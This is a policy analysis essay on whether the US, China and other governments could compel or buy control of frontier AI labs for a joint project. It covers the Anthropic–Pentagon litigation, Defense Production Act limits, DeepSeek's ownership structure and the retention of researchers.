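Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to agree. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) cited people familiar with the meeting, who described two threats. The Pentagon could declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean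 War-era law, to use the software without the company's agreement.

These threats are hard to reconcile, as the law professor Rozenshtein noted in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). One implies that Claude is too risky for the military to use, and the other that the military can't do without it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. By the next day, according to Lawfare, the administration appeared to have dropped the idea of compelling the company and moved to punish it instead. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*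 (2026).

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March, and they had different outcomes.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety, and she blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. But she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a government may reject a supplier's terms as a customer but may not use its other powers to punish the supplier for them.

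In April, the federal appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges were reluctant to interfere with how the military obtained AI during a war, and they thought the harm to one company was fairly limited. On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down mid-operation.

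On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but the wider bans remain blocked.

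The courts constrained the government, but only slowly and partially. The designation that the appeals court upheld stayed in force for the 200 days between Anthropic's petition and the ruling. In September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had nearly finished moving to other models, so Anthropic might not regain the business even if it later won in court. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars.

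Yet the Pentagon never got Claude on its own terms. Anthropic could afford to refuse, since investors valued it at $965 billion in May, two months after the designation. The Pentagon also didn't need Anthropic to agree. Rozenshtein reports that other leading AI companies had already accepted its terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work. By September, officials were describing the early use of frontier models tuned for the military. If Washington wanted an American lab for a joint project, it would probably likewise go to a willing company, unless the project depended on one particular lab.

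### What US law would allow

The Defense Production Act is the closest thing the president has to a power to direct a lab. Its best-established provision lets government agencies such as the Pentagon place priority orders, which a company has to fill before its other orders. The president can also make a company accept a contract, and the government can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Officials used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but have hardly used it since.

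The act is harder to apply to an AI lab than to a copper mill because it is unclear whether the government can demand something a company doesn't already make. Rozenshtein considers two versions of the demand on Anthropic. If the Pentagon wanted the existing Claude without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that it was asking for the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it sells no such product. He thinks the government has a slightly stronger argument here because the allocation power is broad.

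If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, the government's case would be weaker. A retrained model looks like a new product, and by default the regulations let companies reject orders for things they don't supply. Anthropic could also argue that the training reflects its values and that, under the First Amendment, the government can't force it to express different ones. Courts have not settled this. In 2016 a judge refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, but in that case the government relied on a much vaguer law.

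The legal case for ordering a company into a joint project would probably be relatively weak. The president might be able to make OpenAI run a training job for the government on its existing machines, but an order to combine its research with DeepSeek's would require something OpenAI has never sold to anyone. The government would also have to explain how sharing America's best AI with China promoted the national defence. It might argue that sharing reduced the risk of an AI arms race, but this would be an unusual use of a law that Congress wrote to supply a war.

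Compute would be easier to obtain. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the government could use the act to claim so much computing power that no one outside its own project could train a frontier model. The companies would keep their owners but have little compute left for training. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts dispute whether this could work in practice, especially without the support of Congress or the courts.

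Congress also has to keep renewing the act. It lapsed for most of a year in 1990–1991 and again in late 2025. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* gave 30 September 2026 as the expiry date for most of the current act's powers and described a bill to extend them by five years. Presidents of both parties have used the act very broadly. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that it has become a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy, although his examples are mostly subsidies, which companies tend to welcome.

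The president can use export controls and emergency powers without a new vote in Congress, but they are mostly powers to block. The president can stop a foreign takeover of an American lab after a security review. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, but it exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Harvard Law Review essay describes the Act as a weaker legal basis than export law for an order like the one in June. Neither law gives the president a general power to make an American company build something.

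A 1952 Supreme Court ruling limits the US president's power to seize a lab. President Truman feared that a steel strike would cut off supplies for the Korean War, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer left the companies' own presidents in charge, but the companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, decided 55 days after the order, the court ruled 6–3 that the president could not take the mills without authority from Congress. The government gave the mills back, and the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days.

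At the time, the Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Truman's lawyers thought it too slow. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president who seized OpenAI today would therefore have less legal support than Truman had. A court would probably also notice that Congress had once granted the power and then chosen not to keep it.

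Congress could pass a law forcing a lab's owners to sell it to the government, but the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, which usually means the market price. Anthropic was valued in May at roughly what the United States spends on defence in a year. Congress would have to approve the money as well as the purchase, and the owners could spend years in court arguing that the price was too low.

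Taking only the useful parts of a lab would be cheaper, though not simple. The US government can already use a patented invention without permission and leave the owner to sue for payment. A lab's weights and training methods are mainly trade secrets, which the Supreme Court treated as property in a 1984 case, so their owners could also claim compensation. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour, so no law could transfer the engineers, and any who didn't want to work for a joint project could resign.

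### Routes that need less force

A president has good reasons to avoid all this. Some AI policy researchers expect "soft nationalization", in which the government gradually gains control of the labs while leaving them privately owned. It might begin with reporting rules and inspectors, then require approval for large training runs, and perhaps end with government appointees on company boards. This is very close to what the Cairo Review calls state steering in China. The main difference is that an American company can challenge each step in court, if it is willing to antagonize the government.

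Washington has begun to take stakes in companies too. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for subsidies it had already promised. Two months earlier it had obtained a golden share in US Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. Like Beijing's golden shares, this one mainly gives the government the power to block certain decisions. The president can veto moving the headquarters abroad, for example.

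Shares in a frontier lab would cost far more. At its May valuation, 10% of Anthropic would come to about $97 billion, and Congress would almost certainly have to provide the money. The government would then own a minority stake in a company whose other shareholders might not want it to take part in a joint project.

A contract would get Washington closer to what it wants. The government could pay a lab to train a model, second a team and license some of its methods, all on terms that a court would enforce. Existing budgets can cover small contracts, but a frontier training run would probably need new money from Congress. The lab would have to agree, but its managers would then have a reason to make the project succeed, which they might not have under an order.

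Voluntary pledges are even quicker. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. (The administration calls all AI "super intelligence".) On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

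Anthropic is on that list exactly nine months after Hegseth formally declared it a supply-chain risk, so even a bitter dispute doesn't rule out cooperation on something else. But giving its best methods to a project with a Chinese rival is a much bigger thing to ask of a company than hiring an auditor, and companies might want to be paid for it. Since the commitments are voluntary, it is also unclear what Washington would do to a company that missed the deadline, though the June export order gives companies some reason to meet it.

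### Britain and the Netherlands

Other democracies have fewer obstacles than the United States. In April 2025 the British government feared that British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, was about to let the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe go out. The furnaces were the last in Britain that could make steel from iron ore, and restarting them would have been difficult and expensive. The government recalled Parliament on Saturday 12 April, and the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act passed both houses and became law that day.

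The act let ministers tell the company how to use its plant and made disobedience a crime. Jingye kept its shares, while officials arranged deliveries of coking coal and iron ore, the state paid for them, and the furnaces stayed lit. The government actually used its power to direct the company, and Parliament had granted that power in a day because the government had a large majority and few members wanted to be responsible for the plant closing.

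It was also an unusually easy case. The workers wanted to keep the furnaces going and knew how, so the state only had to replace an owner who would not buy the coal. Taking over a lab that was about to close for lack of money might be similar, but not if its researchers objected to the project. British law would also reach only part of Google DeepMind, the most obvious candidate. Its headquarters are in London, but its parent company and much of its compute are in the United States.

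The Dutch government was less successful. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in enormous numbers. On 30 September 2025 the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a Cold War law on the supply of essential goods to gain the power to block or reverse the company's decisions. He feared that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. No government had used the law this way before, and Karremans didn't need a new vote in parliament. In separate proceedings, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and removed the Chinese owner, Wingtech, from control of almost all its shares in Nexperia.

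Nexperia finished most of its chips at a factory in Dongguan, in southern China. In early October, Beijing banned exports from there, and carmakers around the world soon warned that they might have to stop production. The Chinese unit told its staff that they didn't have to follow instructions from the Netherlands, and head office stopped sending it silicon wafers. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after Beijing had begun to allow some chip exports again. The court's measures stayed in place, and the two halves of the company were still in dispute in 2026.

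The Dutch state got control of Nexperia's head office in a day but then could not make the rest of the company work. The trouble came from a factory in another country under a rival government, and a frontier lab might not have a factory like that. But a lab depends on chip suppliers, data centre operators and customers in many places, and anyone taking over a lab should first check which of them would keep cooperating.

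### China and the United States compared

Beijing's clearest advantage is in ownership and in obtaining a copy of a model, because nobody outside the leadership could easily stop it. Its advantage is smallest with staff. The speeds below are rough estimates that assume the company is unwilling to cooperate. If it were willing, a contract would make most of the steps listed under direction in the American column much easier.

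| Part of a lab | Country | Can the state block? | Can it direct? | How fast? | Who could stop or delay it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | China | Yes, through model registration and export rules | Probably, if it only wants a copy | Days | The leadership; ministries could delay |
| | United States | Yes, through export controls, with some legal doubt | Perhaps, for use of an existing model | Hours to block; months to compel | Courts and Congress |
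| Compute | China | Yes, by restricting chips and data centres | Yes in state centres; less easily in private ones | Weeks | Ministries, cities and large companies could delay |
| | United States | Perhaps, by allocating it elsewhere | Yes, through priority orders | Days to weeks | Courts; Congress, by letting the law lapse |
| Code and written methods | China | Yes, through technology export rules | It can order copies but may not notice gaps | Weeks | Managers and engineers who hold things back |
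| | United States | Yes, through export controls | Doubtful without a new law | Months or more | Courts, Congress and staff |
| Staff and tacit knowledge | China | It can stop people from going abroad | It can assign people but not make them share | Months | The staff themselves |
| | United States | It can bar foreign staff from controlled technology | No, because staff can resign | Hours to bar access | Courts and the staff themselves |
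| Ownership | China | Yes, as with Manus | Yes, by expropriation with compensation | Months | In practice, only the leadership |
| | United States | Yes, for foreign takeovers | Only with a law and full payment | Months to years | Congress, courts and owners |
| Customers | China | Yes, at home | State buyers only | Days to weeks | Foreign customers, by leaving |
| | United States | Yes, including users abroad | Federal agencies only | Hours to months | Courts; customers, by leaving |

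## Could founders and investors in China hold up an order?

Founders and investors could probably delay an order and bargain over its terms, but not stop it. Several founders firmly control China's leading AI start-ups, and DeepSeek has raised about $20 billion from outside investors while giving almost none of them a vote. That protects its founder, Liang Wenfeng, from his investors but not from China's leaders, who can pressure him without owning shares. His bargaining power comes mainly from being hard to replace.

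### Who owns the labs and who votes

A shareholder's economic interest is their share of a company's profits, or of the sale price if the company is sold. Shareholder votes decide who sits on the board and whether a merger goes ahead. Practical control is the ability to get managers and staff to do what you want, which a founder can have with few shares and an official can have without owning any.

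At DeepSeek, Liang will cast the votes on shares whose profits will go almost entirely to 31 outside investors. In autumn 2026, these investors put money into a partnership that now holds 17.3% of the company, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). A firm that Liang almost wholly owns has only 0.0001% of the partnership, as 郑 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, but it runs the partnership as general partner.

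The table below relies mostly on WireScreen, which traced the five start-ups' owners through company filings up to 6 August 2026. The DeepSeek row uses newer filings from November. After those filings, IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) put Liang's total economic interest at about 67.4%, down from WireScreen's August calculation of 81.6%.

| Lab | Founders' stake | Who controls the votes? | State investors | Technology companies that invested |
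|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, 67.4% | Liang, apart from one small state stake | National AI fund, 0.39%; others without votes | Tencent, NetEase, JD.com |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, 51.8% of the Beijing company | Probably Yang, but the parent company's register is not public | 18 government bodies, 18.1% in total | Tencent, Alibaba |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, 22.7% | Yan, who had 72.1% of votes at the listing | None listed | Alibaba (12.6%), Tencent |
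| Zhipu | Eight allied shareholders, 30.2% | The same eight, without a majority | Government bodies, 4.9%; Tsinghua University, 3.5% | Tencent, Ant Group, Meituan |
| StepFun | 99% in an outdated register | Unclear until a new register appears | Shanghai state investors and China Life, size unknown | Tencent |

WireScreen sells ownership data, so it has a commercial reason to make hidden stakes look important. Zhipu's figures come from its listing prospectus, but WireScreen calculated many of the others by tracing who owns each shareholder. For every lab except MiniMax, WireScreen's figures cover only the Chinese operating company. Moonshot has a parent company abroad, where foreign venture investors usually hold their shares. Press reports of Alibaba's stake in Moonshot range from about 15% to 36%, and the company has never confirmed a figure. Yang could therefore own half of the Beijing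 company but much less of the whole group.

### DeepSeek's funding and the state's vote

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). In May, Fortune had named a state fund for the chip industry as the lead investor, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang, led the round himself with about 20 billion yuan of his own money, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Tencent invested 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The national AI fund invested only 1 billion, according to an article translated by Sinocism (2026).

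Investors reportedly had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, give up any vote and keep their shares for five years. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* attributes these terms to the technology news site The Information and reports that Reuters could not verify them. A July company filing supports part of this account. It lists the partnership and the national AI fund, which holds 0.28%, as separate shareholders, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026).

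The AI fund was the only outside investor to get a vote, and it can sell its shares at any time. The others got financial information and first refusal on later rounds, according to *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026). Liang's team also insisted on knowing who was behind each investment fund.

The second round, in October, raised another 105.5 billion yuan. *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (东方财富网, 2026) relays figures from The Information showing that state investors supplied about 27% of it, compared with 2% in June. They included the state telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom, which had to join the non-voting partnership like everyone else. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reported that some state investors stayed out because their own rules did not allow such a structure. Investors who asked for better terms were mostly told that the terms were not negotiable.

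The state therefore has much more money in DeepSeek than it did in June but hardly any more formal say. The AI fund bought more shares in the second round and now holds 0.39%, so it can't block or approve anything by itself. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes for a merger or a change to a company's articles. According to 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026), Liang owns 25.6% directly, and the two partnerships that hold the outside investors' money have another 24.3%. A third partnership holds 49.7%, and Liang must hold most of the rest of his interest through it. If he controls that partnership as well as the other two, the AI fund's shares are the only ones he doesn't vote.

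Even as a small shareholder, the fund can attend shareholder meetings, ask to inspect the accounts and challenge a resolution in court. If Liang wanted to sell shares to an outsider, such as an American partner in a joint lab, Chinese law would normally give existing shareholders the chance to buy them first on the same terms. The fund could use that right to keep the shares under Chinese ownership, although Beijing could also forbid the sale, as it did with Manus.

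Published accounts of DeepSeek's funding don't mention the veto or board seat that can come with a golden share, though the fund may have private terms. As far as outsiders can tell, the fund's vote gives Beijing more information about the company and one more way to object, but no way to make DeepSeek join a project.

### Would shares help a founder refuse?

Shares protect a founder from other shareholders. Liang could outvote Tencent if it tried to replace him, but a ministry doesn't need a shareholder vote to give his company an order. Despite the founders' large stakes in Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, the NDRC, the planning agency that ordered the Manus sale undone, told the three companies in late April 2026 not to accept American investment without clearance, according to Fortune.

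A large stake can even make a founder easier to threaten. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) puts Liang's fortune at $36 billion after the June round. Most of that is presumably in DeepSeek and his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which Chinese financial regulators could shut out of the market. Beijing pressured the founders of much bigger companies during the crackdown of 2020–2022.

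DeepSeek's plan to list in Shanghai gives officials another way to pressure Liang. The company reportedly means to file by the end of 2026 and start trading in 2027 (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*). Regulators could delay the listing without explaining why. An early listing would release the first-round investors from their five-year lock-up, so if Beijing delayed it over a joint project, Tencent and the others would have a reason to urge Liang to cooperate.

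Founders might be able to hold up an order because officials could transfer Liang's shares to a state-owned company, but not his judgement about which research ideas deserve scarce chips or his team's loyalty to him. He told investors that his authority in the company rests on consensus, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). If that's true, a manager appointed by Beijing could not simply take over his authority.

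Liang has used this strength against investors. Fan and Li reported that in July DeepSeek told some prospective investors it was suspending the second round, partly because Liang was annoyed by leaks of his remarks at a private meeting. The company was then seeking at least 10 billion yuan. The investors waited, and it eventually raised more than ten times that amount.

This is good evidence of how badly investors wanted to own part of DeepSeek, but weaker evidence of whether Liang could resist the party leadership. The funding terms are consistent with two explanations. China Mobile may have accepted shares without votes because Liang was in a strong position, or because it thought the state didn't need votes when it could influence him through the NDRC or the party.

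Liang's leverage also depends on whether Beijing has alternatives. If a joint project could use any strong Chinese lab and Liang resisted, officials could offer the role and the chips to Yang Zhilin at Moonshot. Liang would have much more leverage if the American side insisted on DeepSeek. Negotiators who name a particular lab early would strengthen its founder's bargaining position.

### The other investors

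Tencent has put 20 billion yuan into DeepSeek and also competes with it. As an investor, it would want compensation if DeepSeek gave its best methods to a joint lab for nothing. But it might also be glad to have a rival's engineers working on something else, provided that Tencent could use whatever they built. It has no vote at DeepSeek, so it would have to take these demands to officials, who would probably listen to a company of its size.

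Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder in MiniMax and owns part of Moonshot, but it isn't among DeepSeek's reported investors. It might argue that its own Qwen team should represent China. Beijing might also need Alibaba's and Tencent's data centres to run the project, which would probably give the two companies more bargaining power than their shares in start-ups would.

Many of DeepSeek's newer investors, including a carmaker, a phone maker and an appliance company, have little to do with AI research. One venture fund that invested about 7.5 billion yuan raised money from 13 listed companies, among them the bubble-tea chain Mixue and the gold and copper miner Zijin, according to 杨. Several investors want to use DeepSeek's models in their own products. An order that took away DeepSeek's best people would cost these investors money and disrupt their plans.

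Beijing would find it harder to contribute the labs listed in Hong Kong quietly. A listed company must promptly disclose events that could move its share price, and the exchange's rules require a shareholder vote on very large disposals. At MiniMax, Yan Junjie could probably win such a vote because his shares carry extra votes. Zhipu's eight allied shareholders have only 30.2%, so other investors might outvote them if enough took part. In June the market valued Zhipu at $95 billion, according to Jiang, and shareholders would want to know what they would get in return for its technology.

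Beijing could avoid these problems by choosing an unlisted lab. That may not be possible for much longer, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun are reportedly preparing to list.

State investors might object too. Moonshot's share register lists 13 direct shareholders, none of them a government body. But WireScreen traced the funds among them back to their own investors and found 18 government bodies, including the national pension fund with 7.4%, Shenzhen's finance bureau with 2.7% and the city of Yangzhou with 1%. These bodies don't act together, and most probably leave decisions about Moonshot to fund managers. Still, the pension fund is supposed to earn money for pensions, and a city may have invested partly to attract jobs. Beijing could tell all of them to accept a loss, but it would first have to decide who should bear it.

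None of these investors could refuse an order from the leadership, but it would be easier to win their cooperation by offering them something in return, and a joint project might give Beijing something to offer. For example, Beijing could let DeepSeek's investors sell access to the Chinese version of the joint model that Goldstein and Salib propose, though Tencent and Alibaba might then demand the same right.

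### One owner or many

Concentrated ownership could make an order easier to carry out. At DeepSeek, Beijing would have to persuade only Liang. He could approve a merger or a licence almost alone, and no minority shareholder could hold out for a better price.

Several American labs have many more owners who matter. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, its non-profit foundation held about 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Each of Anthropic's founders owns only a small share of the company. In July 2026, Fan and Li ranked Liang's $36 billion fortune well above that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, that implies Amodei owned less than 4%. Washington would have to win over boards with legal duties to all these owners, and some investors might sue.

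The contrast is weaker for Google, whose co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still control about half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. An American president who persuaded them would have most of the votes needed for shareholder approval, much as Beijing would if it persuaded Liang.

Having many owners can also make a deal easier, because most shareholders mainly want money. A high enough offer would satisfy most of OpenAI's investors, and they could outvote the rest. With a single owner, the deal depends on what that person wants. Liang already has more money than he could spend, and he says he prices DeepSeek's models below the level that would earn the most, so an offer that Microsoft would gladly accept might not interest him.

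### What Liang Wenfeng might want

The best evidence of Liang's aims is a transcript, leaked in July, of an online meeting he held with investors in May 2026. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that investors who took part confirmed it was genuine. The long version in 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) comes with a warning that software transcribed it and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. Liang was raising money at the time, which gave him a reason to sound principled, and he wasn't discussing a joint project.

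According to 虎嗅网, Liang said the one thing he could not give up was a stable team. Lending 30 engineers to a lab in another country for two years would therefore be a much bigger concession than handing over a model. He might agree more readily if the whole team joined, or if the joint lab opened a site in Hangzhou.

He also wants to publish DeepSeek's models, including the strongest. He told investors that the company's vision requires open source and that he could not organise its people without that vision. His position would be a serious problem for a joint lab that kept its weights secret, as both governments might want for security reasons. It would also be awkward for Beijing if the government wanted to keep a capable model for itself.

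On the other hand, Liang badly needs compute. He said that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. He thought that he would need 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s to train a model as large as the biggest American ones, and that the whole 50 billion yuan from the first round would not be enough. He has since raised twice as much again, but American export controls still limit what he can buy. A joint project could give him access to those chips if Washington agreed. The American side may therefore have more to offer Liang than Beijing does.

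Some of his other views would suit a joint project. He wants to work only on artificial general intelligence and treats products as by-products, so he might welcome a lab that had nothing to sell. He also thinks that any company trying to keep all of AI's profits for itself will fail. But he meant sharing with everyone through open models, and he may feel differently about sharing privately with one American company. His management style could also cause trouble, because DeepSeek tries to leave its staff about half their time for their own ideas, which would be hard to do in a project where two governments expected progress reports.

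Liang's principles are somewhat flexible. He used to reject outside funding and a stock market listing, according to Sinocism, but within six months in 2026 he had raised more than 150 billion yuan, including his own money, and hired a finance chief. He seems to have changed his mind largely because AI research had become expensive. If a joint lab offered him enough chips, he might agree to delay publishing its models. A permanent ban would be much harder for him to accept, and he would have to explain it to his team, which he says open source helps hold together.

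## Would researchers do good work under orders?

Researchers would probably do competent work under orders, but Beijing could not count on getting their best ideas or everything they know. Officials can check that a researcher has arrived at a joint lab much more easily than they can tell whether she is proposing the experiment she thinks most promising or her second choice. Beijing would therefore need many of DeepSeek's most important people to want the project to succeed. Getting their support may be easier than it sounds, because a joint lab could offer them things they already want.

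### Why effort is harder to order than attendance

Most research ideas fail, so it is hard to tell when a reluctant researcher is holding back. Suppose she has one idea with a 30% chance of working and another with a 10% chance, and only she knows which is which. She proposes the weaker one and it fails. If officials initially saw a 50% chance that she was holding back, they should now raise it to only 56%, because the better idea would probably have failed too. Five failures in a row would raise it to about 78%. At three months a project, that would take 15 months, and officials who then punished her would still have about a 22% chance of punishing someone who had done her best.

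Officials could judge a researcher by something easy to measure, such as the number of experiments she finishes. But the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. A researcher who has to finish ten experiments a month will probably pick ten quick, safe ones.

Other experts could judge a researcher's work better than officials can. The people who run Chinese AI know each other well. For example, WireScreen found that 16 of the 52 people in a 2025 who's who of the industry had worked at Microsoft. A professor at Tsinghua might notice that a DeepSeek researcher was working below her usual standard, but he could only assess the ideas she put forward.

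Some of the most valuable ideas are ones that no manager would have known to ask for. One of DeepSeek's best-known inventions, multi-head latent attention, redesigns the part of a model that relates words to each other. It cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of what the common design needs. In a 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, Liang Wenfeng said that a young researcher thought of trying an alternative while summarising how such designs had evolved. DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent months getting it to work. Beijing could have ordered the engineering, but if the researcher had kept his idea to himself, nobody would have known to ask for it.

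Tacit knowledge is even easier to withhold. Imagine that Beijing sends DeepSeek's entire training team to a joint lab in Singapore. They hand over the weights, the code and every document, and they come to work every day. Three weeks into the first big training run, the model's error rate starts to jump. The team follows the manual, going back to an earlier saved copy and skipping the latest data, but this doesn't help. One engineer saw the same pattern in Hangzhou two years ago and suspects a setting that nobody ever wrote down. She says nothing, and the run is delayed by a month. An inspector checking files and attendance would not notice that she had withheld anything.

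The engineer might keep a suggestion to herself without intending sabotage. She might resent living away from her family, or worry that officials would blame her if the suggestion made things worse. Threats could increase that fear of blame, and the safest course for a frightened engineer is to follow the manual.

Liang thinks pressure is bad for research in general. He said at the leaked investor meeting that "if you push too hard, you can't do research" (Royle, 2026, *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t do overtime*), though he was also promoting his company there. DeepSeek doesn't set monthly targets for its staff. Alibaba and Tencent have long relied on very long hours, and Alibaba's Qwen models are among China's best, so pressure doesn't rule out good research. But Alibaba's researchers chose to work there and can leave.

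### Where Chinese AI researchers train and stay

How much choice DeepSeek's researchers have depends partly on where else they could work. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, April 2025) traced the careers of the people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. OpenAlex, a research database, had past and present employers or universities for 201 of the 223 people. Of these 201, 111 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions and 49 had been at an American one at some point, 31 of them for just a year.

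These figures are probably rough, because the database seems to mix up people with the same name. It shows Liang moving back and forth between China and the United States, whereas ChinaTalk's interview describes his background as entirely local. It also lists Wang Bingxuan as having stayed in America, although a DeepSeek researcher of that name left for Tencent in late 2025. Some of the American affiliations are with a children's hospital and a drug company, which are unlikely places for DeepSeek engineers.

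The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 covering seven DeepSeek papers and 356 people. It found much the same pattern. Of the 271 people whose affiliations it could trace, 145 had worked or studied only in China. A core group of 31 appears on all seven papers, and only ten of them are among those 145. DeepSeek's most important researchers may therefore have more ties abroad than their colleagues, if the database has identified them correctly.

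Chinese researchers who do go to America have mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, took a random sample of 175 papers from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of the papers' 675 authors, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten, including Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had moved to Chinese ones, and three had gone elsewhere.

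The two sets of results are compatible. Hoover studied people who work for DeepSeek, so it was bound to find many who had stayed in China or come back. Sheehan and Zhuang studied people who had already chosen America, and they also found signs that fewer researchers now do so. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, Chinese institutions' share of the leading researchers rose from 11% to 28%, while American institutions' share fell from 59% to 42%.

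The location of a joint project's lab could matter a lot. A Chinese engineer in Singapore or California would soon meet American employers, and many engineers like her have chosen to stay abroad. Beijing could try to prevent this by holding engineers' passports or sending them without their families, but that would make them less willing to help. A site in Hangzhou would make losing them less likely, though the American side might not accept it.

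The American half of the lab would probably include many graduates of Chinese universities too. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites an estimate that they made up 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022. They could talk to DeepSeek's engineers in Chinese and might already know some of them. This would make it easier to share tacit knowledge if people wanted to, provided American export rules let researchers without US citizenship or permanent residence take part.

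### What it took to keep DeepSeek's staff

Recent departures from DeepSeek show how hard it is to keep researchers who have good offers. PEdaily's *DeepSeek无人创业* (2026) lists four well-known researchers who left in six months. Luo Fuli went to Xiaomi in November 2025 to run its AI model lab. Wang Bingxuan joined Tencent at the end of 2025, and Ruan Chong became chief scientist of a self-driving company in January 2026. In April 2026 Guo Daya, a lead author on DeepSeek's R1 paper, joined ByteDance to help lead its agent work.

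The four left after the authorities in Zhejiang had reportedly told headhunters not to approach DeepSeek's staff. Beijing may not have cared much about these moves, because all four stayed at Chinese companies. Still, an official instruction and DeepSeek's fame were not enough to stop them leaving.

Money seems to have worked better. According to the Financial Times' *DeepSeek targets $20bn valuation to stop poaching of staff*, DeepSeek first sought outside investors mainly to reassure its researchers. Stock options often make up a large part of an AI researcher's pay, and DeepSeek's options had no clear value because no outsider had ever bought its shares. The newspaper's sources said DeepSeek had no urgent need for cash and had planned to raise only a few hundred million dollars, far less than it eventually did. An industry insider quoted in Liu (2026), *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening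 for Outside Investors May Be to Retain Top Talent*, also thought the round was about pricing the options, but said it came "too late".

That insider seems to have been wrong. By November, PEdaily had heard of very few departures since the first funding round. DeepSeek had a few hundred employees and a valuation above 500 billion yuan, so a senior researcher's options could be worth a fortune.

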